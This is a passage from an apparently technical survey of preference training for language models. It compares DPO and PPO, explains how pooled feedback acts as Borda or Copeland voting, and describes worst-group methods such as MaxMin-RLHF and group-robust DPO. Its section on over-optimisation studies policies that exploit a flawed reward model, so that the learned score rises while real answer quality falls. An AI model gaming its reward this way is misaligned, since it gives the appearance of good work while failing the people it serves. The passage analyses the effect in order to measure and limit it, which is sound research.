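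A more serious limit is the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a tiny model with three equally likely responses and one adjustable number. Raising the number makes the first response more likely, makes the second less likely by the same factor and leaves the third in between. The second response is the best and the third is the worst, but nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third. People mostly choose the first, so DPO raises the number. The best response becomes less likely, and the expected reward falls below where it started, even with unlimited data and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A separate reward model would have learned from the few remaining comparisons that the second response is best, and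 training against it would have lowered the number.

Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but there are far more possible prompts and responses. The example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

### Choosing between them

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, then tuned PPO more carefully and found it better in every test, from dialogue to competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained both methods on identical data and also found PPO better on average. PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in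 truthfulness.

Xu and colleagues offer one explanation. Suppose that the reference model gives two responses half the time each and never gives a third, and that the only comparison in the data favours the first over the second. The DPO loss depends only on those two responses, so it reaches its minimum when the second has a probability of zero. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nobody judged the third response. The KL penalty in PPO would rule this policy out, because the reference model never gives the third response. PPO also keeps sampling responses from the policy during training, so the penalty applies to the responses the policy currently gives.

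Later work suggests that regenerating responses during training matters more than the choice of algorithm. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often they regenerated the responses it learned from. On everyday requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the original model had a win rate of 27.3%. Ordinary DPO, with all responses generated in advance, raised this to 53.2%. With responses regenerated after every update, DPO reached 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. Regenerating them every ten updates still gave DPO 81.6%. On a standard set of mathematics problems, ordinary DPO scored 53.7%, while the methods that regenerated responses during training all scored between 57% and 59%.

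The improvement required a reward model to rank the new responses to the everyday requests. DPO with new responses therefore brings back the reward model and the text generation that made PPO computationally demanding, though not the critic. The win rates come from a language model acting as judge, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

Changes to the DPO loss itself seem to matter less. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with DPO and 19 alternatives, running each method five times. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Five runs could have been too few to detect real gains, since even the best alternative's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. Rankings also changed with model size. SimPO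 was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, partly because the larger model trained with it formatted its answers well. The test problems had known answers, so these results may not carry over to questions of taste or value.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also shows theoretically that the two-stage procedure, DPO or DPO with fresh responses can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the truth. When the true reward depends on only a few features, training a separate reward model can require far fewer comparisons than DPO.

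A developer with a fixed set of comparisons and a small budget has good reason to use DPO. A developer who can afford a reliable reward model should generate new responses, whichever loss they choose. The choice of loss does not determine whose preferences count, because both methods fit the same scores to the same comparisons.

### When a rising score means worse answers

A reward model is estimated from limited data, and training pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model scores highest. Some of these responses are good, but the reward model overrates others. After enough training, the policy may move mostly towards the overrated ones, so that the learned score keeps rising while people would like the answers less, which is called *over-optimisation*.

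Adding a fourth response, D, to the example shows how abruptly this can happen. The reference model gives D once in a thousand times, and that probability is taken from C. D is worthless to the majority, but annotators never saw it, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 2. With a coefficient of 0.5, D's probability rises only to about 1%, and the majority's true expected utility is 0.88. With a coefficient of 0.1, D's probability rises to 98%. The expected learned score rises from 0.90 to 1.98, while the true utility falls to 0.02. The policy has moved about 6.7 nats from the reference model, but the penalty is only 0.1 per nat, so the false reward outweighs it.

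Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If the errors were unrelated to quality, and both the errors and the true scores were normally distributed with the same spread, quality would keep rising by about half as much as the learned score. Quality would fall only if the errors followed some other pattern, such as being worst on unusual responses like D.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised against those smaller models using both PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.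 As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was close to d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats (n = 1,000), and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats (n = 60,000). For PPO, a similar formula fitted well, with log d replacing the d inside the parentheses.

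Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline after it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more.

The KL penalty helped less than theory might suggest. Runs with and without it had about the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty protects quality only when the developer chooses a coefficient that stops the policy near its peak gold score, which the developer can't locate without gold scores.

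DPO and similar methods skip the separate reward model but have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their quality, as judged by GPT-4, also rises and then falls. The curve Gao and colleagues found for PPO fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the methods' tendency to favour long answers changed the trade-off but did not prevent the decline.

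How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in an idealised case where the true scores follow a normal distribution, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL limit and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore justifies raising the KL limit by at most about 0.7 nats, and a hundred times as much data justifies raising it by at most 4.6 nats.

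They tested the effect of data quantity using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the sharply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they simplified the experiments by using a single gold model to supply all the true preferences, so two annotators could disagree only by chance.

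## What happens to disagreement when all feedback is pooled

So far, every annotator in the running example has belonged to the majority. Suppose now that the panel mirrors the stakeholders, so that 80% of the comparisons come from the majority and 20% from the minority. The developer trains on all the comparisons together, ignoring who made each one. This is *pooled training*, the default in both RLHF and DPO.

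### One set of scores for two groups

For any pair of responses, training pushes the reward model's prediction towards the proportion of all comparisons that favour the first response. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this proportion is the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. If both groups in the example follow the Bradley-Terry model, with their utilities as scores, the averages are as follows.

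| Choice | Majority | Minority | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 57% | 35% | 53% |
| A over C | 73% | 27% | 64% |
| B over C | 67% | 40% | 61% |

For A against C, the pooled figure is 9 points from the majority's and 37 points from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled figure's distance from one group's figure always equals the gap between the two groups' figures multiplied by the other group's share.

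One set of scores generally can't match all the averages. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that even when each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the groups combined might not. In the example, the misfit is tiny. If every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A, 0.46 for B and 0 for C, and their predictions are all within 0.2 percentage points of the pooled figures.

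### Pooling as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally common, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

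*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the scores minimise the loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they actually win. In the example, A wins 58% of its comparisons with the other two responses, B wins 54% and C wins 37%, so the pooled ranking puts A, the minority's worst response, first. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the same rule, with the score replaced by how much training raises a response's probability relative to the reference model.

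Borda count doesn't always pick the majority's favourite. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone's choices follow their ranking. X wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% against X but 100% against Z, an average of 70%, so Y comes first even though most annotators like X best. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability. Critics object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

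Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank Y last, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

Developers often ask several people about the same pair and keep only the majority's answer, which changes the rule. X then wins both of its contests and comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify the resulting rule as the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that reward models trained on such labels give the highest score to any response that beats every other by majority. They show that the same holds when each pair has only one label, and offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice.

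That second guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the labels in the data, not to the population. If a different random annotator labels each pair of X, Y and Z, Y beats both other responses in the data 40% of the time, and X does so 36% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle with no winner.

### When the choice of pairs changes the winner

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so the way the developer samples responses can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. The first response has utilities of 6 and 3 for the two groups, the second 1 and 9, and the third 4 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4%, with the other two equally common, moves the first response above the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed.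 More data would not remove this dependence on sampling. In the running example, A comes first however the developer samples the pairs, because it does better than B against every opponent.

Language models make this problem worse by producing many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates can change the learned scores of other responses, so the result depends partly on how often the reference model rephrased each answer. They describe a fix that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone must decide which responses count as similar.

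The Borda result can also fail because a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response. If every annotator prefers response A to response B, Borda count always ranks A above B. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model whose scores are a linear function of fixed features can still rank A below B.

### Why favouring A is not yet an error

The average utility of A across all stakeholders is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, compared with 0.68 for B and 0.20 for C. A is therefore also the best choice for maximizing average benefit, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off group should prefer B, which gives the majority 0.7 and the minority 0.6. Pooled training favors average benefit over the worst-off group, which is defensible, but the developer may not know that using it involves this choice.

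The two rankings agree here partly because people's choices are noisy. When someone likes two responses almost equally, they choose each about half the time, so the comparisons partly reflect how strongly people feel. Average utility would favour B once the minority's share passed one third, and the pooled ranking would switch at almost the same point. But if everyone always chose the response they liked better, the pooled ranking would keep A ahead of B until the minority reached half.

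Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, although the information helps the students who need it far more than it bothers the rest. Judged by average utility, this is an error. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are.

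### What the minority loses

The last stage of training then uses these scores. The table shows the best policies for a KL coefficient of 0.5, depending on whose comparisons the developer uses.

| Panel | A | B | C | Majority's expected utility | Minority's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Majority only | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
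| Pooled, 80–20 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Minority only | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Including the minority's feedback helps them a little, because disagreement shrinks the difference between the scores of A and C from 1 to 0.58, so the policy moves less. But they would still have been better off if the developer had not trained the model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the pooled policy gives A 84% of the time and the minority's expected utility falls to 0.10.

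Chakraborty and colleagues measure such losses with an *alignment gap*. For a given group, they take expected reward minus the KL penalty, and subtract the value that the pooled policy achieves from the value that the group's own best policy achieves. In the example, with a coefficient of 0.5, the gap is about 0.32 for the minority and 0.015 for the majority. Their theorem gives a lower bound:

gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

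- η is the group's share of the feedback.
- ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities. With more, it is the group's distance from some other group, minus the largest distance between that other group and any of the rest.
- β is the KL coefficient.
- D is an upper limit on the size of the features from which the reward model calculates its scores, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is low if the features barely vary in some direction.
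- L is 1 divided by a lower limit on the probability that the policy gives to any response.

According to the bound, a group loses more when it is smaller and more distinctive. The bound assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed, bounded features, that the data is unlimited, and that no response has a probability of zero. It also assumes that one group is further from some other group than any of the rest are. The proof treats the pooled choice probabilities as if one Bradley-Terry model could match them exactly.

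The last step of the proof uses an earlier bound where it needs the square of that bound. Correcting this replaces ε × (1 − η) with its square, which is smaller. An earlier step also fails to square L. Even as printed, the formula gives a weak guarantee. If each response in the example has its own feature, the formula guarantees the minority a gap of at least 0.002, when the true gap is 0.32. A language model gives many possible responses almost no probability, which makes L very large.

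By the proof in the previous section, a group's gap is exactly β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own best policy, so it is zero only if the two policies are the same. The same is true of any other policy, however the developer chose it, so when two groups have different best policies, no single model can be best for both. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but much of the loss comes from having a single model. A fairer rule, such as the worst-group training they propose, can only change how the loss is divided between the groups.

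### Accuracy as a group's share shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how well a pooled reward model predicts each group's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, they trained a reward model on mixtures of the two groups' choices.

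| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices had already occurred when the majority outnumbered the minority two to one. At that ratio, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance, and at ten to one it was right only 42% of the time. When two groups want opposite things, a model that has learned one group's preferences predicts the wrong choices for the other.

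A developer might not notice the decline. If the test data have the same mix of groups as the training data, accuracy is 0.686 at equal shares and 0.689 at ten to one, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other figures. The decline appears only when the developer reports each group separately or weights the groups equally. The researchers weighted them equally in their own total, which fell to 0.568.

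In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, they also trained the policy. Four-fifths of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and one-fifth favoured short reviews. The resulting model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Both experiments used artificial groups with a single, deliberately chosen difference, so they show the mechanism but not how large the effect is among real people.

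### A controlled study of preference averaging

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling with separate reward models. The researchers simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise answers (20 to 35 words), twenty preferred detailed answers (60 to 90 words), and twenty preferred technical, formal answers (40 to 60 words). The researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the responses they had chosen, without using the true groups, and trained one reward model per cluster.

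The pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while the separate models predicted 67.9%. With separate models, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 68.8% for one group, from 40.3% to 73.1% for another, and from 56.2% to 63.5% for the group whose choices the pooled model had predicted most accurately. The difference in accuracy between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

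The researchers conclude that pooling lets majorities dominate, but their design can't show this. They labeled one group the majority and the other two minorities, although all three had 20 members. They found instead that pooling can serve equally large groups unequally.

The pooled model was also a weak baseline, doing worse than chance overall. Both it and the separate models were logistic regressions on sentence embeddings, which are far simpler than the reward models developers use. The paper calls the setting noise-free, but the simulated raters followed their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time. The researchers didn't train a policy either. Three reward models can fit three groups better than one can, but a developer with one assistant still has to decide what to do when the models conflict.

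### Pooling real disagreements

Annotators disagree often enough for the effects of pooling to matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample they checked by hand, they traced most disagreements to causes such as length, format and ambiguous prompts rather than to mistakes.

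In theory, a pooled reward model should give two responses similar scores when people are evenly split. The reward models tested did not reliably do this, even when trained on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's. One model, trained on combined ratings from a five-point scale, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for taking a side almost as much on a divisive question as on a settled one.

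Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical effect of pooling in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, where annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The combined data don't indicate which standard applied to each pair. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds.

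They reduced this by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that the feedback conflicts. When they ranked responses by the low end of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method needs no record of which standard each annotator applied, but it favors caution, because a response that some people love and others hate will score badly.

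## Training for the group that is served worst

With a KL coefficient of 0.5, pooled training gives the majority in the running example an expected utility of 0.83 and the minority 0.26. Worst-group training sets out to raise the lower of these two numbers. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × KL divergence from the reference model

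Chakraborty and colleagues propose this objective for RLHF and call it MaxMin-RLHF. They take it from an egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice, under which a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member. Their version compares groups rather than individuals, so it does not help a person whose tastes differ from those of their group.

### The maximin answer in the running example

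We first ignore the KL penalty, so the developer can choose any policy. Always answering A gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. Always answering B gives them 0.7 and 0.6, which still leaves the minority slightly worse off than the majority. The developer can help the minority by sometimes answering C, which gives the majority 0 and the minority 1. If the policy answers B with probability b and C otherwise, the majority's expected utility is 0.7b and the minority's is 0.6b + (1 − b) = 1 − 0.4b. The two are equal when b = 1/1.1, or about 91%. Both groups then get about 0.636, and no other policy gives the worse-off group more.

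| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average if minority is 20% | Average if minority is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Always B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 91% B, 9% C | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

The utilitarian objection is that maximin training sacrifices too much average utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treat average utility as the natural goal of preference training, and Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy serves people with different preferences best when it follows their average reward. Moving from A to the maximin policy lowers average utility from 0.80 to 0.64. The reference model's average was 0.644, so stakeholders would have been very slightly better off on average without any training.

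The objection gets stronger as the minority gets smaller. The objective doesn't include group sizes, so the solution is the same whether the minority is 20% of stakeholders or 1%. In a population of 100 with one dissenter, 99 people each lose 0.364 so that one person can gain 0.636. The last step, from always B to the mixture, is a net loss even if the groups are equally large, because it takes 0.064 from each member of the majority and gives 0.036 to each member of the minority.

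An egalitarian can reply that even a small group has little reason to accept the result if it loses every time. A practical argument for worst-group training is that it protects a group the developer under-recruited, provided that the panel includes enough of its members to learn what they want. Recruiting more members of a group makes the estimate of their preferences more accurate but does not give those preferences more weight, as it would under pooled training.

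### Why several groups usually share the weight

The maximin problem is equivalent to a game in which an opponent assigns each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the policy then maximises the weighted average of the groups' rewards. The opponent chooses the weights that make this maximum as low as possible, which are about 0.36 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. B and C then both have a weighted average of 0.636 and A has only 0.36, so the policy can't score higher than 0.636. If the opponent put all the weight on one group, the policy would score 1 by always answering A for the majority or C for the minority.

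The KL penalty changes the weights, but the developer still needs the ones at which both groups get the same expected utility. For any set of weights, the best policy has the exponential form derived earlier, with the weighted average of the groups' scores in place of a single score.

| Coefficient | Weight on majority | Weight on minority | A | B | C | Utility for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
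| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.636 |

Worst-group training is therefore a form of weighted averaging in which the weights depend on the conflict between the groups rather than on their sizes. With the higher coefficient, the policy can't concentrate on the compromise, so it helps the minority mostly by answering C more often, and the majority's utility falls from 0.71 before training to 0.56.

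Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make a conflicting claim in an appendix to *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, a paper mainly about training under safety constraints. They apply their method to MaxMin-RLHF and state that the solution always puts the whole weight on one group. If so, a developer could calculate the best penalised score achievable by training for each group alone, then train for the group whose best score is lowest.

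The claim fails in the running example. With a coefficient of 0.5, the best penalised score is 0.816 for the majority alone and 0.545 for the minority alone, so the shortcut is to train for the minority. This gives the minority 0.70 but leaves the majority with 0.40. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.15 from the lower score gives a maximin objective of 0.25, which is worse than both the untrained reference model (0.38) and the policy with weights of 0.24 and 0.76 (0.51).

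The paper's own mathematics shows the mistake. Huang and colleagues prove that the function they minimise when choosing weights for safety constraints is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, and the same reasoning applies to the weights on groups. The function's lowest point can be anywhere in the range of possible weights, including the middle. A single group decides the outcome only if it is still the worst served after the developer trains the model for that group alone.

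The rest of their method still works. The developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them with every group's reward model, and finds the weights that minimise the convex function. The developer then needs to run ordinary training on the weighted reward only once. Huang and colleagues left applying the method to MaxMin-RLHF for future work.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The developer usually does not know the weights, or even who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues first infer the groups from the comparisons, using a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data from a mixture of unknown sources. They then train the policy.

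1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most likely.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Estimate the current policy's expected reward for each group and find the lowest.
5. Use PPO to update the policy for that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.
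6. Return to step 4.

Suppose an annotator in the running example picks A over B, A over C and B over C. These three choices have a probability of 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.67 ≈ 0.28 under the majority's scores and 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.40 ≈ 0.04 under the minority's, so the method assigns the annotator to the majority group. The choice of A over B alone is much weaker evidence, because its probability is 0.57 under the majority's scores and 0.35 under the minority's. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

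Steps 4 to 6 never compute weights, but they have a similar effect to weighting the groups. The policy first moves towards the minority. Once the minority is better served than the majority, the majority gets the next update. If the updates are small, they settle into alternating between the two groups, and each group's share of the updates acts roughly as its weight, so the final policy reflects both groups.

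### The GPT-2 and Tulu 2 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on the film-review task from the last section, where pooled training had produced positive but wordy reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

This conflict was easy to resolve. The simulated majority cared little about length and the simulated minority cared little about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups. No response can do that in the running example, because making a response more pleasing to one group makes it less pleasing to the other.

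The experiment with Tulu 2 used three pairs of groups, including the elementary-school and PhD pair from the last section. GPT-4 again simulated the users, 40 per group, with 30 for training and 10 for testing. The expectation-maximisation step sorted every user correctly by its fourth iteration. The researchers then trained a policy for each pair and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original Tulu 2 on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Its first column gives the ratio of group A to group B in the data for pooled training.

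| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

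After pooled training at a ten-to-one ratio, group B liked the model's answers less than the original model's in all three pairs of groups. MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model for all six groups, and its worse-served group in each pair did 8.5 to 12.4 points better than the worse-served group under ten-to-one pooling.

Part of that advantage may come from the data. Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the separate reward models to users split evenly between the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with pooling at a one-to-one ratio. In that comparison, the worse-served group gained between 0.8 and 5.5 points. With 50 prompts, each prompt counts for two points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

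MaxMin-RLHF also did better than one-to-one pooling for both groups in every pair. If both methods had found the best policies available, giving priority to the worse-off group would usually have left the other group worse off than under pooling. A likely explanation is that two separate reward models fit two opposed groups better than one pooled model does. If so, any sensible rule for combining the two models would have produced some of the improvement. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the plain average of the two reward models, which would have separated the effect of using two models from the effect of prioritizing the worse-off group. GPT-4 both played the annotators and judged the results, so the experiment did not measure how real people with these tastes would judge the answers.

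### Group-robust DPO

DPO has no reward models to compare, so worst-group training needs a different form there. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues developed one in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). The name *group-robust DPO* avoids confusion with the other GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The developer computes the DPO loss separately on each group's comparisons and minimises the largest:

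loss = max over groups g of (average DPO loss on group g's comparisons)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws one comparison at random from the whole dataset, so larger groups come up more often. If the comparison belongs to group g, the algorithm does the following:

- It multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss / s), where η is a step size and s is the group's share of the data, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
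- It takes an ordinary DPO step on that comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight and divided by s.

Dividing each loss by the group's share of the data cancels the advantage of large groups. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons with a typical loss of 0.6, and the minority supplies 20% with a typical loss of 0.9. Five draws will contain about four from the majority, each multiplying its weight by e^0.075, for a total of e^0.3. The one draw from the minority multiplies its weight by e^0.45. The minority gains weight because its loss is higher, and it would gain at the same rate whatever its share of the data. Since the weights accumulate over the whole run, a group that has done badly for a long time gets larger and larger updates.

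Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the average of the policies produced during training approaches the lowest possible value, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which they can guarantee when training changes only the model's last layer.

Group-robust DPO has no reward model, but a more important difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that the developer adds the group's name or description to every prompt. The model can therefore learn to answer A for majority members and C for minority members, without compromising between them. Ramesh and colleagues find that applying the worst-case rule to the KL-penalised reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, changes nothing in their setting, because each group has its own prompts and a single policy can be best for every group. The groups compete only for training effort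 and for the model's limited capacity to represent all their preferences. A developer who can't identify a user's group when the user asks a question would not get this benefit.

The researchers tested the method on real survey data from *GlobalOpinionQA*, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. They used between 309 and 712 questions for each of five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan) and trained Gemma-2B, a small open model. Instead of the DPO loss they used that of *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses and so does not keep pushing them apart:

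loss = (ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

Compared with ordinary IPO, the group-robust version had a lower loss for the worst-served country, ordered that country's response pairs more accurately, and narrowed the gap between countries, averaged over five runs. It put more weight on the second and fifth groups, which the model had predicted worst before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so correcting only for the amount of data would have given them less weight.

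The results provide little information about disagreement within a country. The researchers wanted the model to match how opinion was distributed in each country, but in the training pairs the most popular answer was always labeled as preferred over a randomly chosen alternative. An answer that 40% of a country gave could therefore count as the whole country's preference.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. Giving more weight to the smaller group's data worked almost as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but the robust method had a clear advantage when one group's comparisons were also harder to learn from. They acknowledge that the robust method offers little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

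A group can also have a high loss without being served poorly. If its members are nearly indifferent between the responses and choose almost at random, their average loss can't fall below about 0.69, however good the model is, while a group that agrees 90% of the time can reach 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the indifferent group, even though that group has nothing to gain. Brodkey and colleagues make the same distinction between training loss and welfare when they compare such methods with their own.

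Their method, like group-robust DPO, uses what the system knows about each user. It aims for a policy that no fixed mixture of responses would beat by much in comparisons within any group, even when a user belongs to several groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture would have given 1.08 times the utility that their policy gave. The ratio was 1.28 for Nash training, which gave everyone the same mixture.

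#### Softening the worst case

Because minimising the largest loss can make the average worse, Ramesh and colleagues also describe a compromise with an adjustable parameter χ between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − χ) × average loss + χ × largest loss

The running example shows the effect of χ when the same formula is applied to utilities, with the lowest utility in place of the largest loss, no KL penalty and a minority of 20%. When χ is below 1/6, the best policy is always to answer A. Between 1/6 and about 0.55 it is always to answer B, and above that it is the 91–9 mixture. Giving the worst-served group only modest priority therefore produces the compromise that both groups find acceptable, and lowers average utility by 0.12. In a model with many prompts and a KL penalty, the policy would change more smoothly as χ increased, but the developer would still have to choose χ, and Ramesh and colleagues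 leave open how to do so.

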